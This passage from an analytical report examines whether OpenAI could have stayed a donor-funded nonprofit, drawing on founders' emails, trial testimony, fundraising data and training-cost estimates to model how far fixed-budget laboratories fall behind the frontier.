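In his memo to Musk of 31 January 2018, Brockman also explained how OpenAI could keep the moral high ground, which he called its "biggest tool". He wrote that it should try to remain a nonprofit, give governments advice they could trust, and put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions. It should also make clear that it would not risk destroying the world in a close race, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

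A critic can use the memo to argue that OpenAI gave up its best source of influence when it took investors' money. But Brockman wanted a large laboratory, and in the same memo he asked for custom hardware, a massive data centre and growth from about 40 staff at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He thought OpenAI could be very large and still keep the moral high ground, provided it stayed a nonprofit and did not race recklessly.

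Karen Hao, a journalist who spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019, told The Singju Post that it claimed to be open and collaborative but had already become secretive and competitive. In a 2026 interview that Prophecy Update's *Karen Hao* (2026) reprints in part, she recalls that staff escorted her everywhere and that a security guard had her photograph in case she came in without permission. She attributes the change to Altman's determination to reach AGI before anyone else. To get there first, OpenAI chose to make its language models much larger, and it created the for-profit arm to pay for the computers.

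Rebecca Bellan (2025), in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists, and the cost*, states the objection in its most general form by comparing AI companies to empires, where a belief system justifies expansion even when the consequences contradict the belief's own purpose. By this reasoning, OpenAI can defend any hurried release or secrecy by saying that it must stay ahead to do good later. Unless OpenAI also says when it would stop, its mission no longer limits what it does.

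The founders' emails suggest that business did not cause the secrecy, although Hao visited about two weeks after Microsoft invested $1 billion. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". A nonprofit at the frontier might have become secretive for the same reasons. It would also have faced pressure to release quickly if Google was about to release something similar.

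This objection is therefore about racing, and it would apply to a rich nonprofit too. Business makes the race worse by adding customers to win and investors to reassure. It also gives a company reasons to lobby against rules that would cost it money. The attorneys general imposed a duty to put the mission first in safety decisions, but the open letter's organisers regret that this duty does not explicitly cover lobbying.

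The usual reply is that a principled laboratory with no leading model leaves others to build the leading models. OpenAI made a similar point in its letter to California's attorney general, saying it had changed its structure to pursue the mission against intense competition from companies focused on private gain. Its lawyers also got Campbell to say that, in what she called her speculative opinion, OpenAI had a better approach to safety than Musk's xAI. So at least one critic believes that a less careful company is already at the frontier. But the reply requires OpenAI to be better than whichever company would have taken its place in 2019, and xAI, which Musk founded long after leaving OpenAI, is not an obvious stand-in for that company.

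The signatories of the open letter offer another answer, which is that if OpenAI fears a Chinese company will build AGI first, it could give its computers, staff and intellectual property to another American laboratory or to the government. This is logically sound, and the Charter describes something similar. But it is very hard to imagine a company with shareholders doing it voluntarily, which is part of the critics' argument.

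The force of the objection against the influence argument depends on how much of the conduct is unavoidable. If no laboratory can stay at the frontier without cutting safety work and fighting regulation, a laboratory gains influence by doing what it wanted the influence to prevent. The influence argument then fails if this harm outweighs the good the influence does. If OpenAI could have behaved better and still stayed at the frontier, its conduct is a failure of management, and the argument for being at the frontier still holds.

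One of the incidents Campbell cites looks avoidable. Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it. Campbell did not consider the model very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its systems became more powerful. Delaying the release in one country until the review was finished would hardly have affected OpenAI's lead.

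### Whether the mission needed the frontier

In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as Microsoft supplied. Her answer included the most radical of the critics' claims. She agreed that commercial products needed the compute but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In TechCrunch's account, she conceded more to OpenAI, accepting that building AGI probably required significant funding, and added that a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission.

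The two accounts are compatible if building AGI and achieving the mission are different things, as Campbell evidently thought. Her team had studied the risks of AGI and was particularly concerned that a few companies might come to control most of the world's AI capability. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and she told the jury that the mission would be hard to achieve without such work. Such research depends much more on people and access to information than on a large computing cluster. But her answer about compute was brief, and neither report includes an explanation from her of how a laboratory without leading models would have made AGI safe.

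The Charter does not settle the matter, because it requires OpenAI to be at the cutting edge but also allows for others to fulfil the mission with OpenAI's help. In a letter of May 2025 that Lawfare quotes, Altman admitted that in 2015 the founders "did not have a detailed sense" of how they would accomplish their mission. If so, being at the frontier was a strategy, and someone who rejects the reasons for it can still accept the mission.

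*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) counts the changes to the mission's wording in OpenAI's tax filings. Ebrahim points out that earlier filings gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", while the filing for 2024 gives it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim objects to the loss of "safely" and "unconstrained" and takes this as a sign that profit now has priority. But the new wording also drops the commitment to build AI, so critics who want the old statement back for its promise of safety are asking for a version that fits Campbell's claim less well.

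Hao would abandon the goal of AGI. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she calls it a faith-based idea and recommends specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed relatively few chips. AlphaFold shows that AI can do much good without the largest clusters, but it is a poor model for OpenAI's mission because a better tool for biology does not make someone else's AGI safe. Google also funded the laboratory that built it.

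The open letter's signatories do not go as far as Campbell or Hao. They describe OpenAI's original strategy as a way to avoid becoming either another profit-driven competitor to Google or an academic safety laboratory with no direct influence on cutting-edge AI. The best-known critics of OpenAI's restructuring therefore agree with its founders about the value of working at the frontier.

If Campbell's claim is true, the Charter is wrong that OpenAI "must" be at the cutting edge. OpenAI could then no longer defend investors, product launches and a weaker nonprofit as unavoidable in pursuing its mission. It would have to show that they achieved more than the same people could have achieved with donations and a smaller computer. The claim does not show that staying small would have been better, since being at the cutting edge could be unnecessary and still be the most effective choice.

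## Whether donors, governments or cloud companies would have paid

In May 2026 Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested to Altman in court that OpenAI could have raised its money from philanthropists. "You know that Stanford raised $3 billion, right?" he asked, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman replied that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy.

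Altman's $200 billion is roughly what the OpenAI Foundation's shares in the company are now worth, so he was comparing the value of a shareholding with a research budget. Nobody gave the Foundation that sum, and it would have to sell the shares to spend the money on research. Investors have not put in that much either; the business has raised more than $100 billion since 2019, according to Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026). Donors would have needed to cover each year's costs, and Brockman estimated in his November 2017 notes that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018.

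In the exchange as reported, Molo gave no period for the $3 billion, which is about twice what Stanford receives from donors in a year. Stanford University's *Reports on Federal Awards in Accordance with the Uniform Guidance* (2026) include audited accounts for the university and its two hospitals for the year to August 2025. The accounts list $330 million in gifts for current operations and $1.16 billion in gifts and pledges with conditions attached. Molo may have meant two years of giving, or he may have included bequests that donors say they intend to make, which fundraisers count as new commitments.

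Stanford could not spend all of the $1.5 billion that year. Gifts, including earlier ones whose conditions it had now met, provided about $760 million for its operations, or 4 percent of its operating revenue. Such restrictions are normal. Smith, Puckett and Campisi (2026), in *CASE Insights on Voluntary Support of Education*, found that donors to American universities earmarked 81 percent of their gifts for particular purposes. Only 6 percent of the money came without conditions and was for current operations. Another 28 percent went into restricted endowments, where the university invests the gift and spends the returns.

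Most of these conditions would have restricted OpenAI less than they restrict a university. Stanford cannot spend a cancer gift on physics, but a laboratory with one purpose loses little if a donor insists that the money go to AI research. Donors also gave 10 percent of the total for property, buildings and equipment, which an AI laboratory could have spent on a computer cluster. Endowments would have been a problem, because a $100 million endowment that pays out 5 percent a year buys only $5 million of compute each year.

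OpenAI would have found it harder to build a donor base like Stanford's. About 166,000 people gave to an earlier Stanford campaign that raised $6.2 billion, according to Harvard Magazine's *Stanford sets fundraising record as Harvard plans campaign*. OpenAI had no graduates or grateful patients to ask. But alumni gave only 23 percent of the money in the survey by Smith and colleagues, while foundations gave 29 percent, so a laboratory without alumni could still have sought money from other donors.

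Fiscal 2018 is the better comparison for the years when OpenAI was choosing its structure. Bach (2019) reported in *U.S. Colleges Raised a Record $47 Billion Last Year* that Stanford raised $1.1 billion that year and Harvard $1.4 billion. Molo was therefore right that American donors gave research institutions far more than OpenAI then needed. But OpenAI's own fundraising is the best evidence of how much of that money a two-year-old laboratory could have attracted.

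### What the founders promised and received

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015 Musk told them that this would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce $1 billion. He added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The nonprofit eventually received about $135 million, so most of the announced $1 billion depended on Musk's promise, which he did not keep.

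OpenAI said in 2024 that Musk had given less than $45 million. Musk had claimed $100 million in a 2023 post on X, but under questioning in court he said that "in strict monetary terms" it was $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He had also paid the rent on an office building, which may explain part of the gap between that amount and OpenAI's figure. Altman testified that Musk supplied 28 percent of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020, California Insider reports, which fits $38 million out of about $135 million.

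Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter. At that rate, giving $1 billion would have taken him fifty years. He stopped after the quarrel over control. Brockman testified that at a meeting in August 2017, Musk grew angry about the proposed division of shares and walked out, saying he would withhold new funding. Altman said this left OpenAI with very little time before it ran out of money. Altman and Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors, which Altman called far short of the hundreds of millions, and later billions, that OpenAI needed.

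Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in January 2026, record Musk's complaint that he had not expected to supply 70 percent of the cash. If Musk had given his $38 million by then, the other donors had given only about $16 million. Their total later passed $90 million, so they would have given roughly $75 million after he stopped paying. Musk gave the 70 percent figure during an argument, so it may be imprecise. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety, had also awarded OpenAI $30 million earlier that year, so the estimate works only if much of that grant arrived later. Even so, Musk's departure does not seem to have deterred the other donors, who gave more after he stopped paying than before.

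### What the founders thought they could raise

On 22 September 2017, two days after Musk ended the talks about a for-profit, Zilis sent him a summary of what Altman had told her. According to the summary, Brockman and Sutskever believed donations could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars "if there is a definitive effort", while Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions and was unsure about more. Altman and Brockman went on to raise $50 million, which fits Altman's estimate. That total refutes the higher estimate only if OpenAI made the effort Brockman and Sutskever had in mind.

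Zilis also wrote that "Holden" was irked by the move towards a for-profit and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes this to be Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board. He had not firmly committed, and the $100 million figure came from Altman.

This is the most specific evidence that staying a nonprofit would have brought in money that OpenAI otherwise lost, but it is weak, because Musk was reading Zilis's summary of Altman's account of a conversation with Karnofsky. Altman was also telling Musk that he was happy to keep the nonprofit, so Altman had some reason to make its prospects look good. Karnofsky was still on the board in March 2019, when OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. Perhaps the cap on returns satisfied him, or he had come to think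 that his money would not be enough.

But the offer would have made a large difference at the time. Together, $100 million from Open Philanthropy and the $50 million that Altman and Brockman raised would have reached Brockman's upper limit for 2018, if the two sums did not overlap. Brockman wrote that more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster" at that point. For about a year, money that donors had given or were discussing could have paid for everything OpenAI knew how to use.

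Musk thought donors would never give more. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said he had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who had not even stopped by the office. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, had donated but never came in person. Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. He knew a lot about raising money, but he was also trying to persuade the others to join Tesla. Nobody had to ask donors for $10 billion in 2018, either. OpenAI could have asked for one year's budget, then shown results before asking for more, as most charities do.

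Zilis asked Brockman how he would find billions for a nonprofit when Musk would not risk his own money or give up on Mars. Brockman wondered in his notes why Musk wouldn't, if he really thought that AGI would come first and change everything. Musk feared AGI as much as anyone and was one of the few people who could have paid for several years of research, so his refusal was a bad sign for raising money from people who feared it less.

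By 31 January 2018 Brockman had spoken to more potential backers, and he reported to Musk that they had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. The comparison is hard to interpret because these were the same people. Someone who expects to be offered shares next year has little reason to make a gift now, so the founders' interest in a for-profit may have reduced the donations they could raise. If they had credibly ruled out investment, some of this money would have come as gifts, but probably only a small part, because a person who invests $50 million hopes to get it back.

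### Free computers from Microsoft

OpenAI spent much of its money on compute, so a cloud company could help without giving cash. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI computing worth $60 million at list price, over three years, for $10 million. OpenAI would also test Microsoft's deep learning software, promote it to other researchers, and take part in a joint publicity campaign. Altman sent the terms to Musk, who replied that they made him feel nauseous.

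Altman answered that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the clause about promotion. He had originally wanted only a gift of spare computing time, but his team wanted more certainty that the machines would be available. Musk preferred no contract at all. Four days later, Musk's aide Sam Teller reported that Microsoft would now do the deal "for a full $50m". OpenAI would owe Microsoft only a good-faith effort at OpenAI's discretion, and either side could end the arrangement at any time. Musk accepted, provided Microsoft did not use the deal in its marketing.

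The discount in the first offer was worth $50 million, more than all the cash Musk ever gave. Over three years, that was nearly $17 million a year, compared with his $20 million. Such a gift costs the giver less than the list price, especially if the machines would otherwise stand idle, so a cloud company can be more generous with computers than with money. Microsoft also gave up most of its conditions within a week, so a nonprofit with a good reputation had some bargaining power.

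Microsoft's gifts of computing time probably could not have grown with OpenAI's needs. Microsoft could withdraw at any time, and a company can most easily give away computing time when few customers want to buy it. As AI improved and chips became scarce, Microsoft could have sold the hours it was giving to OpenAI. Its next large commitment was the $1 billion investment in 2019. By then OpenAI was using Google's computers, and Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that he was working on a deal to move to Microsoft.

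Companies might still have paid for something other than a financial return. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that four or five large corporations were interested in investing in OpenAI with returns capped at 50 times their stake, and that they "seem willing just for access reasons". If that was true, OpenAI could perhaps have sold them early access to its research in exchange for compute, without giving them shares. The nonprofit would then have relied on a few powerful customers instead of donors, and those customers would have had their own views about what it published. The founders' published emails do not mention any attempt to sell access in this way.

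### A digital currency

In January 2018 OpenAI hoped to raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering, in which an organisation raises money by selling a new digital currency. Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI might cost that much. Zilis later described the idea as an instrument for buying compute in advance, so buyers would presumably have held a claim on OpenAI's future computing power. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed to the plan in mid-January and told the others that they had solved the long-term funding problem.

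The plan for an initial coin offering (ICO) lasted about two weeks. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about unintended effects. Ten days later Musk withdrew his support because the sale would cause "a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI and everyone associated with the ICO". By then the others no longer liked the idea either.

The cryptocurrency plan would not have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit, since it involved a for-profit subsidiary and most buyers of a new currency hope to sell it at a profit. OpenAI probably would not have raised anything close to $10 billion either. Bitcoin lost most of its value during 2018, and a laboratory that had tied its budget to a coin could have ended the year with angry buyers and very little money. But the founders considered this unusual scheme before they accepted ordinary investors, which counts against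 the suspicion that they had always meant to sell shares and only pretended to look for alternatives.

### Governments

In May 2015 Altman asked Musk about starting "a Manhattan Project for AI", which Y Combinator would run, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The idea of a government project first came up in July 2017, after Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and sent back his three-stage plan, which ended with such a project.

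The founders' published emails contain no request to any government for research money. In his January 2018 memo, Brockman discusses advising governments, but his plan for expansion includes no public funding. OpenAI seems to have put off seeking government money until AGI was close.

Molo could have made a stronger case with Stanford's research contracts than with its fundraising. Sutskever compared AI hardware to a particle accelerator, and physicists do not usually pay for accelerators with gifts. Stanford runs SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy owns and pays for. SLAC's direct costs were $757 million in the year to August 2025, five times Brockman's upper limit for OpenAI in 2018. All of Stanford's research sponsors, including the Department of Energy, paid it $2.3 billion that year, compared with $1.5 billion from donors.

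Government funding would have meant government ownership. Stanford runs SLAC under a management contract, and the government's equipment there is not counted among the university's assets. OpenAI's founders, who had just refused to let one man control AGI, would have had to decide whether control by one government was better. A laboratory that depended on the U.S. government could also hardly have given other governments the unbiased advice Brockman had in mind.

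Public budgets also tend to grow slowly. SLAC's direct costs rose by 19 percent in 2025, a large increase for an established laboratory, but Sutskever expected OpenAI's hardware spending to rise exponentially every year. In 2018 officials would have had to approve exponential increases for a group whose best-known achievement was a program that played a video game. A grant of tens of millions of dollars looks quite possible. But politicians would probably have funded a public laboratory on the scale of SLAC only after seeing something like ChatGPT, and by then OpenAI already had investors.

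### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

Like OpenAI's founders, two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted to fund their laboratory without another company owning it. They recruited Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making it independent of Google, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to get Google to agree, but failed.

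Hoffman, who had kept OpenAI's staff paid when Musk withheld his money, also led its first investment round with the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. Hoffman's $1 billion pledge to DeepMind was more than seven times what OpenAI's nonprofit ever received, and as large as Microsoft's first investment. It was a tenth of the $10 billion that Musk thought would scare donors away, but at least one person was willing to promise a leading laboratory a very large sum.

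DeepMind, however, was a better prospect than OpenAI, with a longer record and a much larger staff. Hoffman never had to pay, and Axios does not report whether he wanted shares in return. Karpathy guessed in January 2018 that DeepMind's running costs might have reached half a billion dollars a year, excluding compute. At that rate, a billion dollars would have lasted about two years. An independent DeepMind would then have had to raise more money, and it would also have had to pay for the computers that Google had been supplying.

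Hassabis ended up benefiting from his failure to leave Google. Axios points out that Google's cash let his scientists do speculative research without worrying much about revenue, while OpenAI was testing advertisements and expecting to lose $14 billion in 2026. Google gave DeepMind some of the freedom that donors were supposed to give OpenAI, although it could take that freedom away.

### How hard OpenAI tried, and what it might have raised

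The founders spent at most about ten weeks seeking donations alone. In early November 2017 they decided to try raising money for the nonprofit "for a time to see what was achievable", in OpenAI's later words. By mid-January they had turned to the digital currency and its for-profit subsidiary. In April Altman told Zilis that he wanted to go ahead with a first round of capped investment within four to six weeks, probably with mostly Hoffman's money.

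Some donors were willing to give, since Musk congratulated the others in January on a successful fundraise. But they gave up relying on donations because they did not believe that donations could grow to billions. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, it wrote that it had not been able to raise "that much money" as a nonprofit. This was true, but it had never spent long asking. It ran no multi-year campaign, made no public appeal on the scale of a university's, and apparently never applied to a government for funding.

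OpenAI had sensible reasons to stop seeking donations early. Fundraising takes up leaders' time, and donors would have had to give more each year just to keep the laboratory in the same position relative to Google. The founders had also spoken to people who could give large amounts and learned that most would rather invest. Another year of asking might have doubled or tripled the $50 million, but it would hardly have changed that preference.

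The largest gifts to science suggest how much more donors could have given OpenAI. Phil Knight, the co-founder of Nike, and his wife Penny gave the University of Oregon $500 million for a science campus in 2016 and another $500 million in 2021, according to Higher Ed Dive. In September 2026 the university announced another $1 billion from them for an engineering college. They also gave Oregon Health & Science University $2 billion for cancer care in August 2025, apparently the largest single gift to any university, according to BestColleges' *These Are the Largest Donations to U.S. Colleges and Universities*.

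Gifts of $100 million or more are extremely rare. Only seven American universities received one in fiscal 2018, a record number, so Karnofsky's possible $100 million would have been among the largest gifts of the year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Knight Donation Tops List of 2025's Biggest Gifts* (2025) puts the total for its annual list at $5 billion, nearly 40 percent of it from the Knights. Brockman testified that OpenAI planned to spend ten times that total on computing in 2026, which is more than any plausible fundraising campaign could have raised.

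For the years around 2019, the ceiling looks much less restrictive. If OpenAI had raised its $50 million, received Karnofsky's $100 million, and found one donor as generous as the Knights were in 2016, it would have had $650 million, or about $160 million a year from 2018 to 2021. If Hoffman or Musk had also given a full $1 billion, the average would have been about $400 million a year. OpenAI would have needed some luck to average $160 million and a great deal to average $400 million. Without such luck, the record suggests roughly $25 million to $50 million a year, perhaps with some free computing.

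A donor-funded OpenAI could therefore have been large by the standards of academic research, and with a little luck it could have met Brockman's 2018 budget several years in a row. It would have struggled to increase that budget as fast as Sutskever wanted. The Knights' biggest gift quadrupled between 2016 and 2025, or about 17 percent growth a year, but Sutskever had asked for more than eight times as many processors at once.

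## How long a donor-funded laboratory could have kept up with training costs

OpenAI's nonprofit spent $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The 2018 figure is about a third of the $150 million upper limit Brockman had set for that year. The filings do not list compute separately, but salaries were about $13 million in 2018, which leaves at most $38 million for computing, compared with $14 million the year before. Donations nearly matched spending, and the laboratory ended 2018 with net assets of $2.2 million. Altman told Musk that December that OpenAI had money for about two more years, so he was presumably counting on future gifts. Donors gave another $33.6 million in 2019, which brought average annual donations over the four years to about $33 million.

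That budget could easily have covered the 5,000 graphics processors that Sutskever requested in a July 2017 email, which OpenAI later published. They would have cost at most $18 million for the first year. In the same email, he predicted that AI hardware would become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which is probably why he thought $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI. Computing power per dollar has risen by only 40 to 50 percent a year, so most of the growth in compute had to come from higher spending by laboratories.

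Brockman testified in 2026 that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year, Reuters reported. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives about the same figure. Fifty billion dollars is five times Sutskever's estimate for the whole path to AGI and nearly a thousand times the nonprofit's entire budget for 2018. Spending has to multiply by about 2.4 every year to grow that much in eight years.

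### What the largest training runs cost

The cost of a training run, the complete process of producing one model from data, depends on who owns the chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. But chips are still worth a lot after a run of a few months. The estimate falls to $40 million if it includes only electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. Estimates based on public rental prices were on average about twice as high as those from this second method.

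A donor-funded laboratory could not have bought $800 million of chips and would have had to rent, so the table below uses rental prices.

| Model | Released | Estimated cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | $43,000 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | about $4 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about $80 million |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | about $400 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | $490 million |
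| Largest models of 2026 | 2026 | $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion |

The GPT-2 figure is Karpathy's, quoted by Willison (2026), and assumes 32 of Google's chips running for a week. For GPT-3, Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of the whole project at $4 million. The final run probably accounted for about half of that, and renting the hardware would double the cost of the run. For GPT-4.5, the research institute Epoch AI gives ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the middle of each range gives about $400 million. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million chip-hours at about $2 each.

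The last row is the least reliable. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, 2.6 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. The range in the table depends on how much cheaper chips had become in the meantime.

Estimates of how fast costs grow also differ. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or 2.5-fold at rental prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's own database, finds that the most expensive known run in July 2026 cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4 had in 2023, which is a doubling each year. Leading laboratories no longer publish details of many of their models, so the database may be missing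 the most expensive run. The table implies growth of about 2.6-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4. The calculations below assume 2.5-fold growth a year.

### How far behind a fixed budget falls

Suppose that the leader spends C on its largest run, a smaller laboratory spends x, and C multiplies by g each year. The smaller laboratory is then spending what the leader spent L years ago, where C = x × g^L. Solving for L gives

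L = ln(C/x) / ln(g).

If the leader spends ten times as much and g is 2.5, L is about 2.5 years. A hundredfold gap means about five years.

A laboratory with a fixed budget falls another year behind the leader every year, however fast the leader's spending grows. If the laboratory's budget multiplies by h each year and the leader's spending by g, the lag grows by 1 − ln(h)/ln(g) years annually. The Knights' largest gifts grew by about 17 percent a year, and a laboratory whose income grew at that rate would still fall ten months further behind every year. Saving would not let it catch up either, because spending two years' money on one run gains only nine months of progress and requires a year's wait.

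The next table applies the formula to four constant yearly budgets, assuming that each laboratory spends a fifth of its budget on its largest run. The smallest budget is roughly what donors gave OpenAI, and the largest is far more than they could plausibly have given. The leader's largest run costs $80 million in March 2023, and that cost multiplies by 2.5 each year. This curve is within a factor of two of the cost of every run listed above except GPT-2, which cost much less. As before, a laboratory leaves the frontier when it is more than six months behind the leader and becomes marginal when it is two years behind.

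| Yearly budget | Largest run | Leaves the frontier | Becomes marginal | Lag in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 million | $7 million | early 2021 | mid-2022 | 6.4 years |
| $100 million | $20 million | spring 2022 | autumn 2023 | 5.2 years |
| $500 million | $100 million | late 2023 | mid-2025 | 3.5 years |
| $3 billion | $600 million | late 2025 | spring 2027 | 1.5 years |

A budget of $3 billion a year, 86 times the smallest budget, would keep a laboratory at the frontier only about five years longer than the smallest would. Spending half the budget on the largest training run, instead of a fifth, would add one year. Using Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.5 would change each date by no more than nine months.

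### Followers pay less for the same capability

A laboratory that spends what the leader spent three years ago gets a better model than the leader had then, because chips and training methods have since improved. The formula leaves out this improvement and treats the two models as equally good. Karpathy reported in January 2026 that he could beat GPT-2's score on a standard set of tests for about $73. The original run had cost 600 times as much, so the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

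If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor d each year, the lag in capability is ln(C/x) / ln(g × d). If g and d are both 2.5, this is half the lag in spending. A tenfold gap in spending puts a laboratory about fifteen months behind, and a laboratory with a constant budget falls only six months further behind each year.

GPT-2 is a small model, and many people spent seven years finding cheaper ways to train it. A follower might not learn the leader's methods as quickly, especially if the leader keeps them secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 as released without their training code. If followers benefited only from cheaper chips, whose performance per dollar Epoch AI says has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of about 5.8 years.

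But according to the same report, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OLMo's developers achieved this with better methods of cleaning and selecting the training data.

The Chinese company Z.ai provides a rough test of both formulas. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. For this 23-fold gap, the first formula predicts a lag of more than three years and the second about 20 months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Z.ai may have greatly increased its spending by then,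 and cybersecurity is only one field. Still, both formulas seem to overestimate how far followers lag.

Part of the explanation may be that followers train on the leaders' outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's finding that another Chinese company, MiniMax, collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. They found only very weak evidence that Z.ai did the same. An American charity that wanted to keep the moral high ground would probably not have trained on a rival's outputs against the rival's wishes.

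The charity could, however, have used open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities become widely available this way in less than a year. By 2026, even a laboratory with $35 million could have worked with a model much better than any it could have trained from scratch. It would have depended on other companies to keep giving their models away, and it would still count as marginal in this report if it trained no general models.

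### Experiments, users and donated computers

Experiments make up a much larger share of the cost of developing models than they did when OpenAI was a nonprofit. For models up to GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that a whole project used 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. Staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total cost. A laboratory could therefore have spent a fifth of its budget on one run without neglecting its other work. But Denain and Wu found that in 2024 the final runs of all the models OpenAI released used only 9.6 percent of its research compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models it never released.

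In theory, followers can skip many of these experiments because the leader has already found out what works. So far there is little evidence for this. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's research compute, which fits the theory, but only 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. MiniMax's share is also about 12 percent if its video models are excluded.

The largest training run has also become a worse measure of what a laboratory can do. Until GPT-5, each GPT model had taken about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than it had used for GPT-4.5. Its spending on research compute was still projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion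 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

The smaller laboratories are further behind OpenAI when compared on all research compute instead of the largest training run. Assuming each laboratory spends half its budget on compute, one with $3 billion a year would have had a sixth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. At that rate, and with costs falling as before, the $3 billion laboratory would have been about eleven months behind on research compute, but almost level on its largest run. For the other three budgets, comparing all research compute adds seven to nine months to the lag.

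A research laboratory without products would not have had to serve hundreds of millions of users, but it would also have given up the revenue from them, which was larger than the cost of the computing they used. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion, roughly a quarter of its compute bill, on running its models for customers, and its revenue was about $3.7 billion. That left nearly $2 billion for other costs, many times what donors had ever given. A nonprofit with paying customers would therefore have been better placed to keep up with training costs than one funded only by donors, although it would first have needed a very good model and the money to train it.

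Donated computers would have helped the smallest laboratory most. Microsoft's 2016 offer was worth $20 million a year at list price. If OpenAI had put it all into one run each year, the $35 million laboratory's largest run would have grown from $7 million to $27 million, bringing it about nine months closer to the leader. Microsoft would have had to provide the machines all at once, because the same hours spread over the year would not have allowed one large, fast run. Repeating the gift every year would have kept the nine-month gain, but the laboratory would still have fallen about six months further behind the leader each year.

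### Which models each budget could have produced

The dates become considerably more favourable if the estimates allow for falling costs but not for the growing share of experiments. The last column shows when each laboratory could have afforded a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

| Yearly budget | Leaves the frontier | Becomes marginal | Lag in December 2026 | Could match GPT-4 |
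|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 million | mid-2021 | mid-2024 | 3.2 years | late 2025 |
| $100 million | autumn 2022 | autumn 2025 | 2.6 years | autumn 2024 |
| $500 million | mid-2024 | mid-2027 | 1.7 years | on release |
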